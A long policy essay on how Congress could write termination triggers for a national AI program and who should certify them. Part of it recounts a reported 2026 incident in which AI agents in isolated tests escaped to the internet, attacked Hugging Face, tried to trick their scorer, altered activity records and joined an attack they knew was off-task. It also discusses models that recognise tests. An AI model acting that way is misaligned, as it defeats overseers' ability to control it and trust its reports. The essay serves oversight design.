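A cap on any supplier's share of spending is easy to check but can still leave a program dependent on one supplier. A 40 percent cap would have allowed the Pentagon's four equal agreements in 2025, even though only one company's model ran on classified systems. A better rule would require at least two qualified suppliers for each essential task. Two or three suppliers would probably provide most of the benefit without giving dozens more companies a reason to defend the program. The rule would be harder to apply to the largest training runs, because paying two labs to build the same frontier model could nearly double the cost.

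Rights to model weights would also make suppliers easier to replace. Deployed Claude models don't change on their own, so the Pentagon could have kept running its existing version through a longer transition if it had held broader rights. But a government with those rights could also keep using a model after the lab withdrew for safety reasons, and each extra copy of the weights would have to be secured. Labs would charge more for these rights or refuse to grant them. A cheaper alternative is the right to use the deployed version for a fixed handover period, plus ownership of any test data and connecting software the government paid for.

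The most useful limit on contractor concentration is probably a tested replacement. Once a year, an agency could move a real task to a second supplier for a week and record how long the change took and what stopped working. In 2025, such a test would have shown the Pentagon that it had no second model on its classified systems. An agency would have to pay to keep a backup ready. It should also try doing the task without AI, because being able to switch suppliers is little evidence that it could close the whole program.

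Separating builders from evaluators would help officials judge whether to stop a program. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the Pentagon's tests of Claude, which is a good start. But cloud providers do some of the testing, and they earn money when customers use AI models. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic. An evaluator for a national AI program should have no financial stake in the labs and a budget that would continue if the program were cancelled. Otherwise, evaluators could lose their jobs for finding that the program should end.

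## Which risk findings could trigger termination, and how would a trigger be written?

An evaluator with secure funding can report that a model is dangerous, but nothing has to stop unless the law attaches a consequence to the report. A termination trigger sets that consequence in advance. Its drafters have to specify what to measure, what result activates the trigger, how certain the finding must be, what has to stop, how soon it must stop, and what would let the work start again. If they leave any of these open, the people running the program will probably decide it themselves during an emergency.

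### A weak draft and a strong one

Suppose Congress wants a national AI program to stop if a model escapes its controls during training or testing. A weak law might tell the director to "take appropriate action, which may include a pause" if a model poses "an unacceptable risk", and to continue once "the risk has been addressed". A strong law would settle each point:

| Part | Weak draft | Strong draft |
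|---|---|---|
| Measure | "Risk" | Whether a model reaches the internet, or any computer system, without authorization |
| Threshold | "Unacceptable" | One confirmed case, whatever the model's apparent purpose |
| Standard of proof | The director's opinion | For the first stop, an alert that staff cannot show to be false within 30 minutes; for a longer halt, a certifier's finding within seven days that a breach is more likely than not |
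| Required action | "Appropriate" steps | Stop the run, then all training and tool-using tests of that model and any model at least as capable |
| Deadline | None | 30 minutes for the run and 24 hours for the rest, counted from the first alert or employee report |
| Restart | When the director is satisfied | A published finding that investigators know the cause and that the repair works in a new test; without one in 180 days, authority to train such models ends |

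The director could obey the weak law by holding a meeting, while an outsider with access to the records could check whether the program had complied with the strong one. The strong law would also exempt work to guard the weights, preserve evidence and investigate the breach. Without a short list of exemptions, managers might relabel ordinary research as safety work.

The deadlines are technically realistic. In August 2026, OpenAI told staff who receive its most serious alerts to pause the flagged activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that by November OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

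### Candidate findings

Dangerous capabilities are the usual candidate, because evaluators can look for them before they cause harm. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. But a government might fund a program to develop this ability, and a trigger based on capability alone would then end the program when it succeeded. A better trigger would require a halt when a model has the ability and the program lacks adequate safeguards.

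Loss of control is a better trigger than capability because it is an event. Evaluators may disagree about how capable a model is, but they can usually establish whether it entered a computer without permission.

If someone steals model weights, it makes sense to halt work on the compromised network, since the thief could also take the next model trained there. Ending the whole program wouldn't recover the stolen weights, and work could resume once the program had secured the network or moved to another one.

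When a model's safeguards fail, the main remedy is to withdraw it from its users. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5 percent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)). A law could set a minimum refusal rate, but outsiders should choose the tricks, because a program could raise its score by choosing easier ones.

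Congress could name a sign that a program has lost its purpose, since no laboratory test can show this. One such sign would be a private model that matches the program's target at lower cost in two consecutive reviews. Because a loss of purpose is not an emergency, this trigger should lead to a vote on closure.

### A proposal for a government AGI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for pausing a national program. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should start such a project. She proposes "intolerable risk thresholds" that would halt development, with lower thresholds for reporting so that leaders hear about a danger before it requires a halt. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed ability.

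Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately through one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Staff would have about an hour to justify the stop, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, ending with a board of technical experts. The president could also order a halt.

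The project would need the board's approval at four kinds of checkpoint: before the main training run, after it, before internal use, and before giving a model wider access. At each one, the team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to agree, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

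Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that an employee could commit sabotage by misusing the power to stop a run, and suggests limiting that power to about an hour. She also concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. She leaves the thresholds to further research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise lists as an open question how a US national project could recognize that its strategy is too dangerous.

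### What became of the companies' promises

Several AI companies have promised to stop under certain conditions. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists such promises among the usual parts of these companies' policies.

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures did not keep up with its models' abilities. By 2025, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, the policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious rival was overtaking it. A new version in February 2026 dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. It commits Anthropic to delay development only if the company believes it is leading the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argued that stopping while others continued would not make the world safer.

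Google DeepMind's promise was weaker from the start. Its May 2024 framework let the company choose between a hold and other measures, such as more precise tests, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. Under later wording, the response may include a hold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed further development only if a model's risk was "high" or below once safeguards were in place. It exempted safety work and described pausing as a last resort. The 2025 version is worded more firmly and requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, and its leaders make the final decision. The company may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable protections, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective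 than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

The OpenAI clause had its first real test on August 7, 2026, when the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, but continued smaller-scale training. It restarted the large run on August 28, confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical, and released Astra on September 3.

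OpenAI's pause is the best evidence so far that a threshold written in advance can slow a leading developer. OpenAI reported great cost and delay. But it delayed only parts of the work, and it both set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. The pause also followed a serious security incident, so nobody can tell how much the threshold achieved on its own. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by mid-August.

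Sixteen companies had made a broader promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to define intolerable risks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) reaffirmed this the following February. About a dozen companies later published safety policies, but the Seoul text had no enforcement mechanism, and Anthropic's 2026 revision is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise.

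California and the European Union have since set legal requirements for the largest developers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers those requirements. OpenAI's halt clause is in the separate Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, so it is unclear whether a regulator could enforce the clause. OpenAI has also proposed common thresholds at which every lab would have to prove its safeguards before continuing, but it did not specify the first one (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026)).

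### Applying the strong draft to the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on problems, some of which had no solution. The AI agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their main goal was to learn how to trick the program that scored their answers. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the models also hacked four other services.

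The strong draft would have applied well before the attack. An agent first reached the internet without permission on May 26, during training, 46 days before agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. An OpenAI team noticed disallowed access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant that access was. They had the affected system rebuilt and resumed testing. Under the strong draft, the team's observation would have triggered a halt to that model's training within a day, and the July test would probably not have gone ahead on schedule. Under the weak draft, a director could have treated the breach as an ordinary security fault.

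The trigger would still have depended on someone monitoring the tests. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. A law should therefore require monitoring, because otherwise the people running a program could avoid the trigger by not monitoring it.

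Under the strong draft, OpenAI would have taken longer to restart its large training run. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at the company. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether the planned repairs would work, the two questions the strong draft requires investigators to answer. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI restarted the run two days after METR published its report. The strong draft covers any model at least as capable as the one that escaped, so it would probably have delayed Astra too, although Astra took no part in the attack.

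The investigators also found that agents had altered about 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 activity records examined. The changes found were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out larger ones. A certifier would therefore need records that the models cannot access.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, Axios reported. Any confirmed breach of this kind would meet the strong draft, which applies whatever the model's purpose. The restart rule allows for breaches made possible by human error, such as staff connecting a test to the internet by mistake, where some people will think the strong draft too strict. Repairing the connection would take little time, and the program would then have to show in a new test that the model stops when its surroundings seem real.

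### False alarms

A break-in leaves evidence that investigators can examine, but a test that predicts one can be wrong in both directions. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 models would escape their controls in real use. A test catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe models. The program could act on one test, or require a second and act only if both raise an alarm. The results also depend on whether dangerous models can tell that they are being tested:

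| Situation | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9 | 49.5 | 15% | 1 |
| Two independent tests | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% | 1.9 |
| One test, and half the dangerous models recognize it and behave well | 4.5 | 49.5 | 8% | 5.5 |
| Two tests, and the same half recognize both | 4.1 | 2.5 | 62% | 5.9 |

With one test, about 85 percent of alarms are false, because safe models are much more common than unsafe ones. This is a strong argument against ending a program after one bad result, but a much weaker argument against pausing it.

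Suppose a pause costs $100 million, closing the program costs $10 billion, and either would prevent the harm if the danger is real. After one alarm, a pause is worthwhile if the harm would be at least $650 million, while closure is worthwhile only if it would be at least $65 billion. After two alarms, the threshold for closure falls to about $13 billion.

If a missed dangerous model would cause $200 billion in harm, the best policy is to pause after the first alarm and close after the second. For every 1,000 models, this policy misses 0.9 more dangerous ones than immediate closure would, but avoids 47 mistaken closures. If the harm would exceed about $530 billion, the additional misses cost more than the mistaken closures, and immediate closure is better. People who fear human extinction can therefore consistently want a harsher rule, although a longer pause for investigation might protect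 them just as well.

### Models that recognize tests

A second test removes most false alarms, but it does not help with models that recognize both tests. In the last row of the table, most alarms are real, yet the program misses nearly six of the ten dangerous models. A good result is therefore weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell when someone is testing it.

The agents in the July incident tried to produce the evidence they thought their tester wanted. They already had many of the answers but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI was not doing. They spent days looking for ways to fake a legitimate solution.

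After the incident, OpenAI built a simulated version of the test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra may well be better behaved, but it may also have recognized that it was being tested. Even if a model doesn't recognize the test, it could have no failures in 100 tests and still have a true failure rate of about 3 percent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and at that rate 300 of every 10,000 would fail.

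A trigger should therefore also use evidence from ordinary work, where a model has fewer cues that it is being tested. The 2025 Preparedness Framework suggests that if a model may be hiding its abilities, evaluators can assume those abilities are as high as the evidence allows. Hastings-Woodhouse goes further and argues that development should pause if there is clear evidence that evaluators cannot develop reliable tests in time.

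### Automatic termination or graduated steps

Automatic termination leaves officials nothing to negotiate, and preset limits seemed to help in the experiments on escalation. But if a single finding can end a program, everyone who works on it has a reason not to look for one. METR acknowledged a milder form of this problem. Its investigators worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

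Graduated steps reduce that pressure because the first finding has only minor consequences. But a program can remain at the first step indefinitely, or pass each review, as most weapons programs do after a cost breach. The strong draft tries to avoid this by making the first and last steps automatic. The run stops without anyone's approval, and the authority to train ends after 180 days unless the certifier has allowed a restart. The certifier makes that decision between the two steps, once investigators have had time to find out what happened.

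The law would also need a rule for repeated breaches, because a repair can fail quickly. OpenAI had rebuilt the compromised system by July 8, and agents used it to get back onto the internet the same day. Congress could let a program restart once after a confirmed breach, then require a new vote if the same model or its successor escaped again within a year.

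## Who decides that a termination trigger has been met?

Under the strong draft, a certifier decides whether a model probably escaped and, later, whether the program may restart. American laws often assign such decisions to an official who would be hurt by an adverse finding. For example, the Secretary of Defense decides whether to save a weapons program after its costs exceed a set limit. Two foreign-aid laws show how officials can avoid an unwelcome finding and still claim to have obeyed the law.

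### Pakistan and the Pressler Amendment

In the 1980s Pakistan passed American aid to the rebels fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan while secretly working on a nuclear bomb. The Pressler Amendment, which Congress passed in August 1985, barred most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that the country did not "possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one.

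Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler*, by a Pakistani nuclear historian, recounts that in March 1984 a Senate committee adopted a stricter test, under which the president also had to certify that Pakistan was not developing or acquiring a bomb. Six days later the committee voted 9 to 8 to drop that requirement. The word "possess" left room for interpretation. In an unofficial report, State Department lawyers reasoned that a country possessed a bomb if it had all the parts, even if it stored them separately, but not if it lacked one essential part, even if it had simply chosen to stop there.

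Presidents Reagan and Bush certified Pakistan five times between 1985 and 1989. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) documents the hardest year, 1987. In July, customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani buyer seeking special steel for enriching uranium. In August, a senior American diplomat told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, that the country had enriched uranium above 90 percent, although Zia had promised Reagan to stay below 5 percent. The head of the US arms control agency asked Reagan to delay certification to keep up the pressure, but Secretary of State George Shultz recommended certifying at once. Reagan certified on December 17, the same day a jury convicted Pervez.

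A month later, Reagan invoked the Solarz Amendment, which cut off aid to countries that illegally sought bomb materials in the United States, and then waived the cutoff. He had therefore told Congress that Pakistan had no bomb and that it had been seeking materials to make one. Both statements could be true, but only because the Pressler Amendment's test was whether Pakistan possessed a bomb.

The people making the five certifications had strong reasons not to learn too much, though possibly none of the certifications was false. The declassified records in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* show that officials feared a truthful account from Pakistan would make certification impossible, and that they obscured its nuclear activities to protect the aid. The law also let presidents say very little. The finding in Bush (1989), *Memorandum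 on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, is a single sentence that gives no evidence and does not define "possess".

In October 1990 Bush did not certify. The amendment barred aid "unless" the president had certified (the word is still in *22 USC 2375*), so he could stop the aid without formally accusing Pakistan of anything. Pakistan stood to lose about $500 million, and the United States withheld 28 F-16 fighter jets. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989, so the United States had much less to lose by not certifying. New evidence may also have influenced the decision. A chronology in Pressler (1995), *Pakistan and the F-16's*, quotes Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan as saying that Pakistan had machined six warheads in July 1990.

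Even then, the administration reportedly asked Congress to let it continue the aid for six months (The Christian Science Monitor, *US Nuclear Concerns Endanger Pakistan Aid*). Congress loosened the restrictions in 1995 and later let the president waive them indefinitely (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Sanctions*).

Senator Larry Pressler defended his amendment as a compromise, arguing that without it Congress might have ended the aid in 1985 and damaged the effort to drive the Soviets out of Afghanistan. That is a reasonable defense of a lenient law, but it doesn't show that the president was a good judge of the facts. According to the historian in Dawn, American officials indicated to Pakistan before the amendment passed that the president would certify for as long as the aid package lasted. If so, the decision to certify was made before anyone had reviewed the evidence.

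### Egypt in 2013

On July 3, 2013, Egypt's army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. Section 7008 of the annual U.S. foreign-aid law barred most direct aid to a government after a military coup against a "duly elected" leader. The provision had no waiver at the time. It also set no deadline for deciding whether a coup had taken place and did not specify what form the decision should take, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2023).

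The State Department spent more than three weeks studying whether a coup had taken place in Egypt, which would have required cutting off aid, and concluded that it did not have to decide. In a press briefing reprinted in Wittes (2013), *If You Think You Had a Bad Day on Friday*, the department's spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, said, "We have determined we're not going to make a determination". She argued that aid to Egypt served national security and a return to democracy. Reporters replied that the administration could have asked Congress for an exception. A critic in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Egypt Obama Coups and Law* thought the administration should have announced that the law left it no choice. Congress later passed special language that let aid to Egypt continue under certain conditions.

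The Congressional Research Service lists ten coups after which the government applied the coup law, including the 2014 coup in Thailand, a treaty ally. But it also gives seven examples of upheavals after which the government did not. In Honduras in 2009, officials accepted that there had been a coup but said it was not strictly a "military" one. In Niger in 2010, they decided the ousted president had stayed past his term and was no longer "duly elected". They suspended aid in both cases, but as a policy choice, which left them free to restart it.

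In the 2023 budget year Congress added a national security waiver, which raised some hope that officials would be more candid if a finding no longer restricted what they could do. In October 2023 the State Department formally recognized coups in Niger and Gabon. The Niger finding still took about 11 weeks, and two cases are too few to show that the waiver made a difference.

### Five more independent arrangements

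Congress has sometimes given safety judgments to people who do not run the program. Five of these arrangements compare as follows:

| Body | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Its own inspectors at each nuclear power plant | Can refuse a license or order a shutdown |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | A legal right to enter the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites | Advises; the Secretary of Energy must reply but may refuse |
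| The Pentagon's operational test office | A legal right to the Pentagon records it needs | Approves test plans and must report before full production, but cannot block it |
| NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | Studies and plans that NASA refers to it | Advises |
| Annual assessment by the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories | Nearly complete, because the laboratories maintain the weapons | Advises; cabinet secretaries must pass the reports on unaltered |

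The Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies, and the NRC took over safety regulation. In 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in the earthquake calculations for their pipes, and in 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty.

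The NRC mostly regulates private companies, while the other four arrangements cover the government's own programs and cannot stop them. That is discouraging for a national AI program, but one exception is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility that needs NRC licenses for its reactors. It shut down all five of its working reactors in 1985 over safety problems and could not restart the first until the NRC agreed in 1988. A government program can therefore operate under a regulator that it does not control.

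Advice can still lead to cancellation. In 1985 the first director of the Pentagon's test office reported that the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun did not protect troops adequately in simulated combat, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it after the government had spent about $1.8 billion. But the Pentagon also controls the size of the office, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 people to 46.

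NASA's panel has a weaker record. All its members resigned in September 2003, seven months after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, amid criticism that the panel had little influence. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) reports that the current members plan to recommend that NASA re-examine Artemis IV, planned as its first Moon landing with astronauts since 1972. NASA requires only one uncrewed landing of the new lander and no test of its return to lunar orbit. NASA's administrator decides how to respond, and he wants to land before President Trump leaves office and before China gets there.

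The nuclear safety board has better legal access to information, but it has had to fight for it. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that limited what the board could see, and Congress did not strengthen the board's rights until December 2019. The board had no power of its own to penalize the department for withholding information.

The laboratory directors report each year on whether the country's nuclear weapons are safe and reliable and whether the government needs to resume explosive testing. They are partly judging their own work, so the law requires them to use separate teams to challenge their conclusions. The most useful rule lets the Secretaries of Energy and Defense add comments to the reports, but not change them, before they go to the president and then Congress. In 1987, Congress received Reagan's conclusion without the arms control agency's objections. A similar rule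 would have sent Congress those objections, in classified form if necessary.

### Candidates for an AI program

The main candidates to certify findings about a national AI program have very different weaknesses:

| Candidate | Expertise | Secret access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Good | Good, for staff with clearances | Weak | Days |
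| Inspector general | Limited at first | Good, with some exceptions | Moderate | Months |
| New commission | Good, if it can hire | As good as its founding law | Moderate | Days, with staff on site |
| Outside evaluators | Very good | Only what their contract allows | Moderate | Days to weeks |
| Court | Weak | Good in a special court | Strong | Weeks to months |
| International panel | Good | Very poor | Strong toward any one government | Months or longer |

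CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, was designed to test models under voluntary agreements with developers, without any power to stop them. The Trump administration renamed the center in June 2025 and also assigned it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. CAISI therefore combines testing with promotion, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. It could supply evidence quickly, but it should not have the final say on a program that the president wants to continue.

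Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for an AGI project, like those Congress created for Afghanistan's reconstruction and the 2008 bank bailout. Inspectors general can demand records, protect whistleblowers and report problems, but they cannot order a halt. In some departments, including Defense, the secretary can block an investigation on national security grounds. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

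Outside evaluators such as METR probably have the best technical knowledge, but OpenAI's agreement with them in the Hugging Face investigation excluded two crucial questions. Congress also probably could not give a private group the final decision on a government program, so a government official would have to adopt the group's finding.

Judges are the hardest to remove, and the surveillance court shows they can handle secrets. But they would need technical advisers, somebody would have to bring a case, and they tend to defer to the executive on national security. A court is better suited to ordering a program to obey a finding or hand over records than to deciding whether a model has escaped.

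Governments are unlikely to show their most secret models to an international panel that includes their rivals. The United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its job is to summarize research. An international body would make more sense as part of a treaty under which several countries stopped their programs together.

A new commission with its own technical staff therefore looks like the best certifier. CAISI and outside evaluators could run tests for it, and an inspector general could check that the program's records were complete. Congress could not use its own auditors as the certifier, because officers it can remove are not allowed to carry out the laws. The commission's staff would need to work at the program's sites and receive activity records directly, because the strong draft allows only seven days for a finding.

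### Removal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 90 years, Congress could make a commission more independent by letting the president remove its members only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court largely ended that power on June 29, 2026, in a case about Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission member whom Trump had fired in March 2025. The only reason she received was that her service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

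The Court ruled 6 to 3 that the firing was lawful. It reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of commissions without cause. Those commissions presumably include the NRC, where Trump had already fired a commissioner in June 2025.

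On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI commission would have no such tradition. The Court also left open whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers appointed by a department head. Even if it can, such an officer would be a poor choice to decide whether a trigger has been met if the same department ran the AI program.

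An advisory commission might have a better claim to protection from removal, because it might not be using executive power. But the Court did not define the limits of that power, and an advisory commission could not stop a program. Congress should therefore assume that the president can fire any certifier with the power to halt one.

The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and supermajority votes as other tools available to Congress. How well these work for an AI program depends on what happens when the commission does not act.

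### Should silence stop the program?

If the president said nothing, aid stopped under the Pressler Amendment but could continue under the coup law. Whether an AI program stops or continues when its commission makes no finding would similarly determine how useful it was for a president to fire the commission's members.

Suppose a program needs a decision on its next training run. Three of the five commissioners consider it safe and two do not, so the president fires the two:

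| Rule | Before the firings | After the firings |
|---|---|---|
| The run stops unless two-thirds of those voting approve | Stopped, 3 to 2 | Allowed, 3 to 0 |
| The run stops unless four commissioners approve | Stopped | Stopped until the Senate confirms another supporter |
| The run continues unless four commissioners object | Allowed | Allowed |

Firing commissioners is much less useful under the second rule, because the program needs four votes to continue and a vacancy doesn't supply one. Under the third rule, the president could protect a program even from a unanimous commission by firing any two members before they voted, which would leave too few to cast the four votes needed to end it.

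The second rule would not stop a president whose party controls the Senate from filling the seats with supporters. The law should also bar temporary appointees, as federal law already generally does for such boards.

If a program needs a commission's approval to continue, the commission's failure to act can also halt a safe program. For about six months in 2017, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had too few members to act, and major gas pipelines had to wait for approval. Senators who disliked an AI program could stop it without voting against it, by refusing to confirm commissioners. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a simple majority for reversible decisions, such as changing a test method, and a supermajority for decisions such as using a new model inside the project. The default when the commission does not act could vary in the same way. Ordinary research would continue unless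 the commission objected, while training a more capable model or restarting after a breach would need approval.

A divided commission should have the same effect as a silent one. If two of five experts still think a model is likely to escape, a pause is usually reasonable, for the same reasons it is worthwhile after a single alarm. But the strong draft also ends the authority to train after 180 days without a certified restart, so vacancies on the commission could close a program that nobody had found dangerous. Congress could stop the 180-day count while the commission had fewer than four members but keep the training pause in place.

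There needs to be a separate rule for when the program withholds data. If it withheld records for more than, say, 48 hours, its permission to train could lapse until it produced them. Managers would then have a reason to cooperate, which the Energy Department lacked in its dispute with the nuclear safety board. The rule would need an exception for records destroyed by accident, and the inspector general could check whether the program's claims of such losses were true.

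### Should unelected experts have this power?

Voters can remove a president who makes a bad decision about AI, but not a commissioner who does. The majority in *Slaughter* had a similar concern about accountability. That concern is especially serious here because deciding how much danger to accept is partly a value judgment. An engineer may know how likely a model is to escape without any special claim to decide whether a cure for cancer is worth that risk.

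The choice of experts can also affect the decision. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who had were likely to see the risk differently. A president could get a lenient or a strict commission by choosing which kind of expert to nominate. For the nuclear safety board, the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates, and no party may hold more than three of the five seats. Similar rules would help here, but party membership is a poor guide to someone's views on AI.

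Congress can answer much of the objection by dividing the decision. Elected legislators would set the threshold in the law, and the commission would decide only whether the facts met it. The president could then override a halt by signing a public order that accepted the commission's finding and explained why the program should continue anyway. Classified details could go to Congress separately. Voters would know whom to blame, and the president would have less reason to fire the commissioners or pressure them to change their findings.

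Overrides could become routine. In 1987 Representative James Leach complained that the Solarz Amendment put the administration "so much on the spot" that a waiver was almost inevitable. Reagan's waiver did at least put Pakistan's attempt to buy bomb materials on the record, which his Pressler certification had not. But an accurate record would do little to reduce the danger if the president had overridden a correct warning about a dangerous model. An override could therefore expire after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it, and it could exclude any training run that would produce a more capable model.

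## Can a legislature bind itself to stop a program?

A Congress that limits presidential overrides to 30 days cannot prevent a later Congress from removing the limit. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that an act of Parliament cannot restrict the power of later parliaments (Sanders 2021, *State Con Law Case of the Week*). The US Supreme Court likewise said in 1853 that no legislature can "disarm their successors" of their lawmaking powers, a passage quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013). *Legislative Entrenchment* (Vermeule and Posner 2002) argues against this rule but accepts that the Court treats it as an axiom.

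Congress could repeal a termination trigger, postpone it or narrow its definitions the day before it applied. But a trigger, like a sunset clause, means that an AI program's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to pass a law to get their way. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can usually block a law to save a program that stops automatically, just as they could usually block a law to stop it if there were no trigger.

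A policy can also last because of the political support behind it. Levinson and Sachs give the example of labor law, which affects the strength of unions and therefore of the Democratic candidates they support. An AI program would gain similar support from its contractors, while fewer groups would have a reason to defend its termination trigger.

Contracts bind a government more firmly than its own laws do. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government owed damages to savings and loans after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised them. The government may likewise have to pay damages if Congress breaks a contract to buy computing power, but it would owe none for continuing a program that Congress had promised to end.

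### Chadha and Bowsher

Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions limit how Congress can build an automatic stop into a program. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) arose after the attorney general allowed Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, to remain in the country. The House reversed that decision under a law that let either chamber do so. The Court struck down this power because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president.

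Congress can still require a vote of both chambers, but the effect depends on whether the vote is to stop the program or to continue it. If a president wants an AI program to continue after a breach and Congress must pass a resolution to stop it, the president can veto the resolution, and opponents then need two-thirds of both chambers. If the program stops unless Congress passes a resolution to continue it, either chamber can end it by doing nothing. This second rule gives each chamber nearly the power that *Chadha* took away, and it is lawful because the original law already requires the program to stop. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation's second stage of funding worked this way.

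The second case concerned the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985, which set falling limits on the federal deficit. If the deficit was going to exceed the limit, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, calculated the necessary spending cuts and the president had to order them without changes. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that deciding the cuts was an executive power, which Congress could not assign to an officer it could remove.

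Justice Byron White objected that Congress was unlikely to remove the Comptroller General, because removal required a stated cause and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The majority replied that the power to remove the officer would make him obedient even if Congress never used it.

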